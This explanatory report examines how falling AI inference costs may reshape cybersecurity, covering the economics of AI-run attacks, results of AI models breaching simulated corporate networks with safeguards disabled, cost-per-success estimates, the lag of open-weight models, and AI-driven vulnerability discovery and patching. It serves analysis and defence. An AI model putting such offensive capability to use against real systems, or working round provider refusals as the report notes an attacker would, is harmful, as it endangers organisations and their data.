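# How cheap AI inference could change cybersecurity

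## What does the argument say?

Artificial intelligence models can now find security flaws in program code and carry out much of a computer attack with little human direction, and the price of using them this way keeps falling. Cybersecurity, the protection of computers and data from theft, tampering and disruption, has always depended partly on skilled attackers being scarce and expensive. If a machine can supply their skill for a small fee, attacks may become more common, but defenders may also find and repair more flaws before anyone exploits them. It is unclear how this will affect ordinary organisations and whether they should still run their own software.

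In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Anthropic gave it only to a limited number of companies, according to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). A day after the announcement, an administrator of the discussion site LessWrong posted a notice to users titled *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, and extended the warning to "anything else."

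Governments soon gave similar warnings. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported a similar warning in November from Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who blamed old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, after a test on a cyber range, a simulated network for measuring attack ability. Two OpenAI models broke through the range in every run they completed, although its builders had planted no flaws. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was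 watching the network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a trade-press account, the NCSC now thinks any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

### One company and its email

Marlow Tiles, an invented company, has an email system and a payroll database. If Marlow installs mail software on its own server, keeps the server running and applies every update itself, its email is self-hosted software. If it pays a provider to run and update the mail system, which staff use over the internet, its email is a hosted service. The payroll database is an internal-only system, which means nobody can reach it from the public internet without first passing an access control, such as a company login. Who runs a system is a separate choice from who can reach it, so Marlow could run its own mail server and still put it behind the login.

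Suppose the mail software contains a programming mistake that lets a stranger read messages without a password. The mistake is a vulnerability, and a working way to use it is an exploit. The vulnerability is a zero-day as long as no fix exists. Once the maker publishes the flaw along with a fix, called a patch, it becomes a known flaw, but it still endangers Marlow until someone there installs the patch. Patch lag is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system. If Marlow rents its email service, the provider installs the patch for all its customers, and Marlow may never hear of the flaw.

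Patch lag can do great harm. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the case of Equifax, an American credit agency. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit that Equifax used for its web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax patched within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers broke in through that application on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans.

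Inference means running a trained model to get output. Providers usually charge for it by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of a word. An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own, using tools, to complete a task such as probing Marlow's mail server. Whoever sends the agent pays for every token it reads and writes. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time. Their developers mostly sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse. An open-weight model is one whose files are public, so anyone can run it without the developer's supervision.

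### The four steps

The argument that cheap inference will reorganise cybersecurity goes like this:

1. Cheaper inference makes more attack attempts worthwhile.
2. It also makes searching code for flaws cheaper, for attackers and defenders alike.
3. When both sides can find flaws easily, the advantage goes to whoever finds and installs fixes fastest.
4. Software therefore moves to hosted providers, and organisations take what cannot move off the public internet.

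Different authors supply different parts of the argument, and a reader can accept the early steps but reject the last. Testing any step requires repeated measurements over years. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) recommended a framework that sorts such measurements into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The framework's creators want security companies to publish their figures as time series.

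### More attempts

A criminal out for money attacks when *p* × *V* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attempt in 200 against firms like Marlow succeeds and that a success brings in £6,000. The average attempt is then worth £30. That isn't enough for a skilled person who needs a day for each one, but an agent that does it for £10 in tokens clears £20 on average and can try every firm of Marlow's size in the country. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also concludes that attackers who work at massive scale can tolerate low success rates, even more so as inference gets cheaper.

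Murphy and Stone add that cost was never the only thing limiting attacks. Attacks also needed trained people, who were far fewer than the badly defended companies and whom the police sometimes caught. An agent can do the work, coach a beginner through it, and leave fewer of the personal traces that investigators use to identify attackers. Beginners who have the ability without the skill are often outsiders, unrestrained by professional norms, according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). Murphy and Stone therefore worry most about what they call trailing-edge organisations, probably including Marlow, that spend little on security and have got by because nobody took the trouble to attack them.

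Tokens are only part of *c*, though. A ransom gang still has to bargain with its victims and launder the payments, and if that work is the bottleneck, cheaper tokens will change little. A rise in attempts as prices fall, especially against small firms that attackers used to ignore, would support this step. If attempts stayed flat as prices fell, that would undermine it. If attempts surged but nearly all failed, the step would be true but fairly harmless. Martin reported that at the start of November 2026 experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found, though the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) already advises organisations on defending themselves against attacks that use AI agents.

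### Cheaper search for both sides

The maker of Marlow's mail software can search it for flaws with the same model an attacker uses. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, thinks the search helps the maker more, because patching a flaw denies it to attackers for good. *Vulns and LLMs*, from ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt web-security service, expects AI audits to level the playing field for the average software project and calls for making them cheaper. It allows that some projects may get left behind, and that a rare few are so carefully built that the models find little. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects the ability to find flaws to spread well beyond one company's model. It argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage shifts to whatever people still do better than AI, such as niche skills or work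 as an insider.

Making the search for software flaws cheaper for everyone may not help attackers and defenders equally. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular program can use it against every organisation that runs the program, spreading the cost of the search over many victims. Defenders get the same economy only if they share what they find, as Schneier points out; otherwise each pays for its own search. The dispute is over the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to hold off a given amount of attacker spending. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) presents an extreme version of this idea, in which security is a contest over who spends more tokens.

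A test of this step would compare how much attackers and defenders each spend to find the same flaw with the same model. Attackers often lack the source code, the human-readable text of a program, so the comparison has to include searches without it. It would be good news for defenders if repeated scans of the same program found fewer and fewer flaws. It would be bad news if attackers regularly got in through flaws that the maker's own scans had missed, or if there were a lasting gap in who may use the best models.

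### The race to repair

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix, tests it and installs it. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) argues that flaws will probably be found faster than organisations can fix them. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, tells organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Each update also needs to be installed quickly, because AI models can work out the original flaw from the patch, and can do so in bulk, as Park and Shih (2026) note in *Rethinking the ‘Flight to Safety’ post Mythos*. Marlow can't always install a patch the same afternoon, because an update sometimes breaks the system it is meant to protect. Large organisations test patches first and take longer still.

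*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works the idea out mathematically. In its Stackelberg game, the defender commits first by choosing how much to spend on finding flaws faster and repairing them faster, and the attacker responds by choosing how much effort to put in. Discovery and repair each start at a rate of 1. When attacks are very cheap (0.125 in the model's units), the best plan leaves discovery at 1 and raises repair to 2.40. Compared with improving discovery alone, this cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost twice as much, the best plan raises both rates, discovery to 1.21 and repair to 2.30. At an attack cost of 0.6, the defender can deter the attacker entirely with or without the option of faster repair, which only makes deterrence cheaper. The modellers chose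 the parameters themselves and did not take them from a real organisation, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

The most important measurements for testing this step are how soon attackers start to use a flaw after its fix appears and how long organisations take to install the fix. The step gains support if attackers get faster, organisations don't, and break-ins mainly hit organisations that patch slowly. It loses support if attackers mostly get in through zero-days, which have no patch yet, or through stolen passwords and deceived staff. AI might also write and test fixes so reliably that organisations everywhere patch faster, which would leave few slow ones. Schneier lists whether this will happen among the things nobody yet knows.

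### The move to hosted services

If safety depends on how quickly flaws are fixed, rented email looks better than Marlow's own server. The Mythos essay on Schneier on Security distinguishes standard cloud applications, whose providers can deploy updates quickly, from industrial equipment and household devices, which seldom get updates and belong behind a restrictive firewall. Official advice on exposure supports the same choice. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* urges organisations to minimise the number of systems they expose to the internet. The British NCSC, according to KBY Technologies, suggests moving many such systems behind identity checks or a corporate VPN, an encrypted private connection.

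Park and Shih, who write for the investment firm Forgepoint Capital, come closest to stating the step outright. They expect the lasting pressure to patch to favour better-resourced and more centralised projects if each new generation of models exposes another large wave of flaws. That prediction depends on further large waves, though they expect the present one to be the biggest and think it could last anywhere from months to a few years. They also suspect that many buyers want someone to blame as much as they want security, and will choose a large vendor whether or not it patches well.

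Marlow might instead keep its server. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor. AI also makes it easier for firms to write their own software, but *Will AI Eat SaaS Lunch*, published by the business school INSEAD in INSEAD Knowledge, argues that few are likely to, since they would have no vendor to sue or buy patches from.

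Companies also choose hosted software for reasons other than patch speed. *Software companies buying software* (2026) describes new vendors that default to fully managed services because this gives them control over deployment and lets them manage capacity better. A growing share of hosted software would therefore prove little by itself. Stronger evidence would be customers naming patch speed as their reason for moving, or hosted customers suffering fewer break-ins than similar firms that run comparable software themselves. A breach at one provider that reached all its customers at once would be evidence against the argument. For systems behind a login, the useful comparison is between break-ins before and after an organisation put them there, including those by attackers who stole a staff member's account.

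Some apparent evidence concerns who may read a program's code, which is a separate decision from who runs the software. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet explains that the scheduling company Cal.com stopped publishing its production code because AI can scan open code for flaws, but left an open version for hobbyists.

### Three meanings of centralisation

People who predict that AI will centralise cybersecurity can mean different things. Under the four steps above, software would become centralised, with the email of Marlow and many other firms ending up on the machines of a few hosted services. This would create concentration risk, the danger that one failure harms many organisations because they depend on the same provider.

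Defensive AI could become concentrated in a few companies even if organisations kept their software where it is now. Marlow might keep its own server and still depend on one of a handful of AI developers to scan it. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects the near-term benefits to go to the best-funded defenders and to those protected by major AI companies and platforms. Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has twice worked on cyber issues in the White House, adds that most countries might have to entrust their defence to American or Chinese firms. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives an economic reason for pooling defence, which is that recognising an attack campaign takes signals from many organisations' networks and no single organisation has them all. Organisations could share these signals with one another or through a public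 body, without a single owner, though the paper's analysis predicts that they will share too little.

Finally, security decisions could move to governments. Martin reports that Britain has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. A further £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Security companies and open-source developers are to build the agents, which will run on an NCSC platform and draw on the agency's knowledge of current threats. The state would therefore gain influence over defence without owning the models or hosting anyone's software. Governments can also take defensive tools away. Healey cites the American government's brief shutdown of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a sign of how much defences supplied by a few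 AI companies would depend on politics.

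## What does an AI-run attack cost?

An attack is profitable when *p* × *V* > *c*, or equivalently when the gain *V* exceeds *c*/*p*, the cost per success. For an AI agent, *c* is the number of tokens it uses per attempt times the price per token. At $1 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 20 million tokens costs $20, and if one attempt in four works, each success costs $80 on average. Token price, tokens per attempt and success rate have each changed differently since late 2025, and reports often present an improvement in one of them as a fall in the total cost.

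### The price of a token

Providers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it writes. The essay *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* gives Claude Mythos Preview's list prices as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous top model, was listed at a fifth of those prices, so the per-token price of the most capable model rose in April 2026.

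*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, has the best public cost comparison across models. It prices a simulated network attack that uses 100 million tokens. The attack cost about $85 on both Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On two Chinese open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the open-weight models, AISI used advertised prices but ran the tests through other providers, so real bills may differ.

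An attacker can now get last winter's level of ability for much less than it cost then, but the price of using the best available model has not fallen as steadily. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the simulated attack as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier, and costs a little over half as much. The savings can be much larger on shorter tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

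### Tokens per attempt

The number of tokens an agent uses grows faster than the length of the job. AISI compared how long a human expert needs for a task with how many tokens an agent needs, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from the research institute METR. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a task that takes the expert a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions and a week's task billions. At the Opus rate of about 85 cents per million tokens, a billion tokens cost about $850. A week's task therefore costs roughly a thousand times as much as an hour's task when an agent does it, but only forty times as much when a person does it, assuming a forty-hour week. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but they suggest that agents undercut people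 most on short, repetitive work and least on long campaigns.

Extra tokens also bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so on hard tasks a modest improvement can require an exponentially larger budget. In an invented example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time with 10 million tokens, 30% with 20 million and 40% with 40 million. The average number of tokens used per success then rises from 50 million to 67 million to 100 million. Long attempts therefore make sense only when a short attempt has almost no chance of succeeding.

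Attacks that older models could already carry out get cheaper with each generation, but the attacks that have only just become possible are long and expensive. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, counting everything the model read, wrote and reasoned through, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. Later models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve, but across the study's benchmarks the more consistent gains were in how many tasks they could solve and how reliably they solved them.

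Most individual attempts still cost little. According to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one difficult AISI challenge in 10 minutes and 22 seconds for $1.73. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of tests by AISI and the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of an AISI attempt with a 50-million-token limit at about $10 and the maximum at $60. Most of Irregular's challenges cost between $1 and $20, and the hardest cost up to $100.

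Cost per success does not fall with every model release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about as much per success as GPT-5.5, or slightly more. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular ran the Astra evaluation with OpenAI, so it is not fully independent.

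### The Last Ones

The most quoted price of an AI-run attack comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The network's builders put its weaknesses there on purpose, and the attacker starts with access to the network.

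In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but declined to say whether it could beat a well-defended one. Mythos failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial site, where it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

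AISI gave no dollar figure, but Breunig estimated that the 100 million tokens used in each attempt cost $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten. That works out to about $42,000 for each of the three successes. Hiring a person would cost less, since 20 hours of expert work at an illustrative $100 an hour comes to $2,000.

The $12,500 is too high, probably by a lot. It charges every token at Mythos's output price, but most of the tokens an agent uses are cheaper input. The agent resends its working record to the model at every step, and providers heavily discount text that the model has just processed. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, whose first version carried the $12,500 in its title, now calls the figure "a ceiling, not a bill." AISI's $85 for the same number of tokens on Opus 4.6 better reflects the real mix. Since Mythos's list prices were five times as high, a similar mix would put an attempt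 at about $425 and a success at about $1,400. These estimates are rough because nobody has published Mythos's split between input and output tokens, but they reverse the earlier comparison by making the AI cheaper than the human expert.

Ten attempts are also too few to pin down a success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, so even at a fixed $12,500 per attempt, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $19,000 to $190,000. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, which halves the cost per success if the cost of an attempt stayed the same. It also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching the original Mythos Preview.

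Breunig was worried that none of the models given the full budget showed diminishing returns. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version of Mythos stopped making much progress on The Last Ones within the 100 million tokens, after completing a high share of the steps but not all of them. For this network, at least, spending more seems to help little after a certain point.

### Zero Energy

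The Last Ones had a deliberate way in, so a model might have beaten it just by being good at finding planted weaknesses. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, to test whether models could succeed without one. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its controls as stronger than those of The Last Ones.

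GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

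Dividing the median cost by the median time gives about $10 an hour for GPT-6 Astra and $11 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model's attacks cost less only because they took a little over a third as long. It also succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its cost per success is nearly the same as its cost per attempt. A model with a true success rate of about 74% could still succeed twelve times out of twelve, but even at that rate a success would cost only around $230.

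AISI said that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen before on its ranges. It also said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that tier is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Applying the result to real companies, the NCSC judged that the latest models can break into some company networks on their own, given the level of security companies have, according to a Korean press report (정, 2026, *오픈AI 최신 모델, 홀로 가상 기업망 뚫었다...비용은 단돈 50달러*).

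Several things about the test make $168 a poor guide to what a criminal would pay, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) has the fullest account of them. One is that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they were effectively intruders who already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test the two stages separately, with one start outside the network and one inside.

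Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it, so the test can't show whether a model would go unnoticed for 15 hours on a network with a security team. Every run that defenders stop raises the cost per success. Alias Robotics, which sells security AI, reports on its own site that adding AI defenders to a range cut the attackers' success rate from 100% to between 0% and 55%. A success costs about 1.8 times as much at 55% as at 100%, and at 0% no amount of spending buys one. These figures come from a vendor and a different range, so they can't be applied directly to Astra, but they show how sensitive cost per success is to the defence.

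The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less network to cover. Unlike a real attacker, they had no internet access. AISI considers the results a lower bound.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and the public can't buy that version. OpenAI offers the more permissive release only to security users it has vetted. OpenAI measured its safeguards itself, and its *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get forbidden cyber help out of it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker using the public model would have to get past refusals and avoid losing the account, and the $168 doesn't include the expense of doing either.

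### Did the cost fall from $42,000 to $168?

Based on the two ranges, the price of a successful attack seems to have fallen by a factor of 250 in under eight months.

| Range and model | Successes | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | $12,500 at most; perhaps $425 | $42,000 at most; perhaps $1,400 |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | same assumptions | $21,000 at most; perhaps $700 |
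| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 (median) | about $429 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) | about $168 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not published | none to calculate |

Much of the apparent fall in cost comes from comparing Breunig's ceiling with AISI's estimate of what its runs actually cost. Measured from $1,400, the cost fell by a factor of about eight, though this still compares attacks on different networks by different companies' models. Zero Energy is the harder range, so the real improvement is bigger than the dollar figures suggest, but AISI can't say by how much.

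The most reliable comparison is between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which attacked the same network under the same conditions. The cost was about 60% lower with GPT-6.2 Astra.

A run like GPT-6.2 Astra's, at about £130, is also too expensive to aim at everyone. If a successful attack on Marlow Tiles brings in £6,000, about one run in 45 has to succeed just to cover the cost of tokens. A model that succeeded in every laboratory run could easily reach that rate, but it would struggle if most firms' defences or OpenAI's safeguards stopped it.

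### Can a cheap model do the job?

A run on DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, so an attacker could buy about 140 of them for the price of one median run on GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower price helps the attacker only if at least one of those runs succeeds.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer known online as antirez, objects to the case for small models, arguing that weak models guess. Guessing can make a model look much better than it is, because a model that calls all code dangerous will get a perfect score if it is tested only on code known to contain a flaw. The tester also has to show it sound code and count the false alarms, because somebody has to check each one, and that person's time can easily cost more than the tokens saved.

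AISI's tests are harder to pass by guessing, because the model has to retrieve the hidden string or complete the step. Cheap models do well on its short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, and cost about 1/45 as much on tasks where both were fully reliable. A criminal who only needs short, checkable jobs done has little reason to pay for a frontier model.

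On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old mid-range Anthropic model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such models lack the security skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. Either way, buying more attempts may not help. If a model gets stuck at the same step every time, all 140 cheap runs will fail. McFadyen and colleagues' analysis suggests that Sonnet 4.5, which stopped improving on The Last Ones well before the other models did, was limited by ability rather than budget.

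For now, cheap models seem good enough for parts of an attack but not for a whole one. An attacker could use a cheap model for the easy steps and pay for a better one when the cheap one gets stuck, so a whole attack may cost less than running a frontier model from start to finish. AISI's published tests run each model alone, so they don't measure the cost of combining models.

### The open-weight lag

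Besides their price, open-weight models matter because their developers can't ban users or withdraw the model, and others can remove the safeguards. Defenders therefore have roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier before people can use a given ability without supervision.

AISI puts that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from its narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February. The seven-month figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them, but they are closer to a real attack. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model's cyber ability similar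 to that of Opus 4.6. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it lagged less in cybersecurity than it did overall.

Open-weight models now trail the frontier by fewer months, but that need not mean a smaller gap in ability, because the frontier has sped up. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. AISI measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, in hours of human work. At the old pace, a model six to ten months behind could handle tasks about 40% to 60% as long as the frontier model could. At the newer pace, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about 35% to 55% as long. By this estimate, open-weight models have fallen slightly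 further behind in ability.

Defenders most need to know when open-weight models will reach a fixed level of ability. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027, and the ranges suggest the later end. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of models, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Those two models also far exceeded the 4.7-month doubling trend, and it is still unclear whether they started a faster trend or made a single leap. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for the three OpenAI models.

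If an open-weight model does get through Zero Energy in 2027, its availability may matter more than its price. Even if a run still cost the full $168, an attacker would no longer need OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI couldn't stop the attacker by closing an account.

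## How well does AI find software flaws, and can repairs keep up?

A model that can break into a simulated network can also search a real program's code for mistakes. Since early 2026, several software makers and AI developers have published how many flaws their models found this way. The totals range from 22 to 37,966, partly because the organizations counted different things.

### From suspicion to fix

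Suppose the maker of Marlow's mail software runs a model over its code. The model returns a list of candidates, which are places where it suspects a security flaw. An engineer checks them, and the real ones are called confirmed flaws. Only some of these are exploitable, because outsiders may be unable to reach the flawed code, or a second defence may stop the attack. A programmer then writes fixes and the maker releases them, but Marlow still has to install the update.

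In a hypothetical example, a search might produce 1,000 candidate flaws, of which 600 are confirmed, 100 are exploitable, 80 have written fixes and 50 have released fixes. The AI model's maker could truthfully announce any of these numbers. If it announced its candidates while a competitor with identical results announced its released fixes, the maker's model could look twenty times better.

Two projects can also count flaws differently at the same stage. Publicly known flaws usually get an entry in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Mozilla grouped 316 flaws fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser into three CVE entries, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The Linux kernel team, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, gives a separate entry to almost any fix that might affect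 security. Comparing CVE totals therefore makes Firefox appear to have far fewer flaws than Linux, whether or not it does.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let about 50 partner organisations search their own software with Mythos Preview. After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

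Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's findings. By convention, the industry keeps a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so Anthropic had a good reason to hold back details in May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier still objected to having to take the company's word, and he found it odd that so few of the flaws had been patched.

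Anthropic reported that by May, Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. At that rate, just under 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as high or critical.

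Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard of these searches, covering all its models and all levels of severity. On 2 November it stood like this:

| Stage | What the count includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every distinct suspicion, before any checking | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that outside firms checked | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real | 6,009 |
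| Reported | 1,862 sent after review, 3,225 sent without it | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Reports that a project's maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but that rate may not hold for all 37,966, because they had checked only one in six and Anthropic sends them the apparently serious ones first. The confirmed group also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Still, the high rate shows that the model seldom reports a nonexistent flaw among the cases it rates as serious, a big change from a year earlier, when false reports annoyed maintainers.

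Maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the reported flaws. In May they had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported by then, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons at the time: the 90-day window had barely opened, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, the first reason no longer applied to flaws reported before August. The two percentages can't show whether maintainers are getting slower, because they cover different mixes of severity and new reports keep enlarging the total.

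In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings nearly five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which will happen more often if findings wait longer for review.

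Garrity also doubts the confirmation rate, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. That argument is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and logs a new version. But three of Anthropic's totals did fall in the November update because the company discovered that many flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

### Firefox

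Mozilla's figures are easier to interpret because the same organisation finds, rates and fixes the flaws, and it counts only released fixes. A monthly chart reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison shows 17 to 31 security fixes a month in 2025, 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. April's total exceeded the 258 fixes for all of 2025.

Of the 423 flaws, Mythos Preview found 271 that were fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. It found about a third of these with Mythos but fixed them in other releases, about a third with other models, and the rest with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual input to see if it breaks. In total, Mythos found a little over 300 flaws, or nearly three-quarters.

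Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases the rating on the kind of failure it sees and generally doesn't try to build an attack, because it would rather spend the time on fixes. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could take over a browser with that flaw. Firefox also has several layers of defence, and an attacker usually has to get through more than one. Mozilla's logs showed the models repeatedly trying one line of attack that an earlier redesign had closed off.

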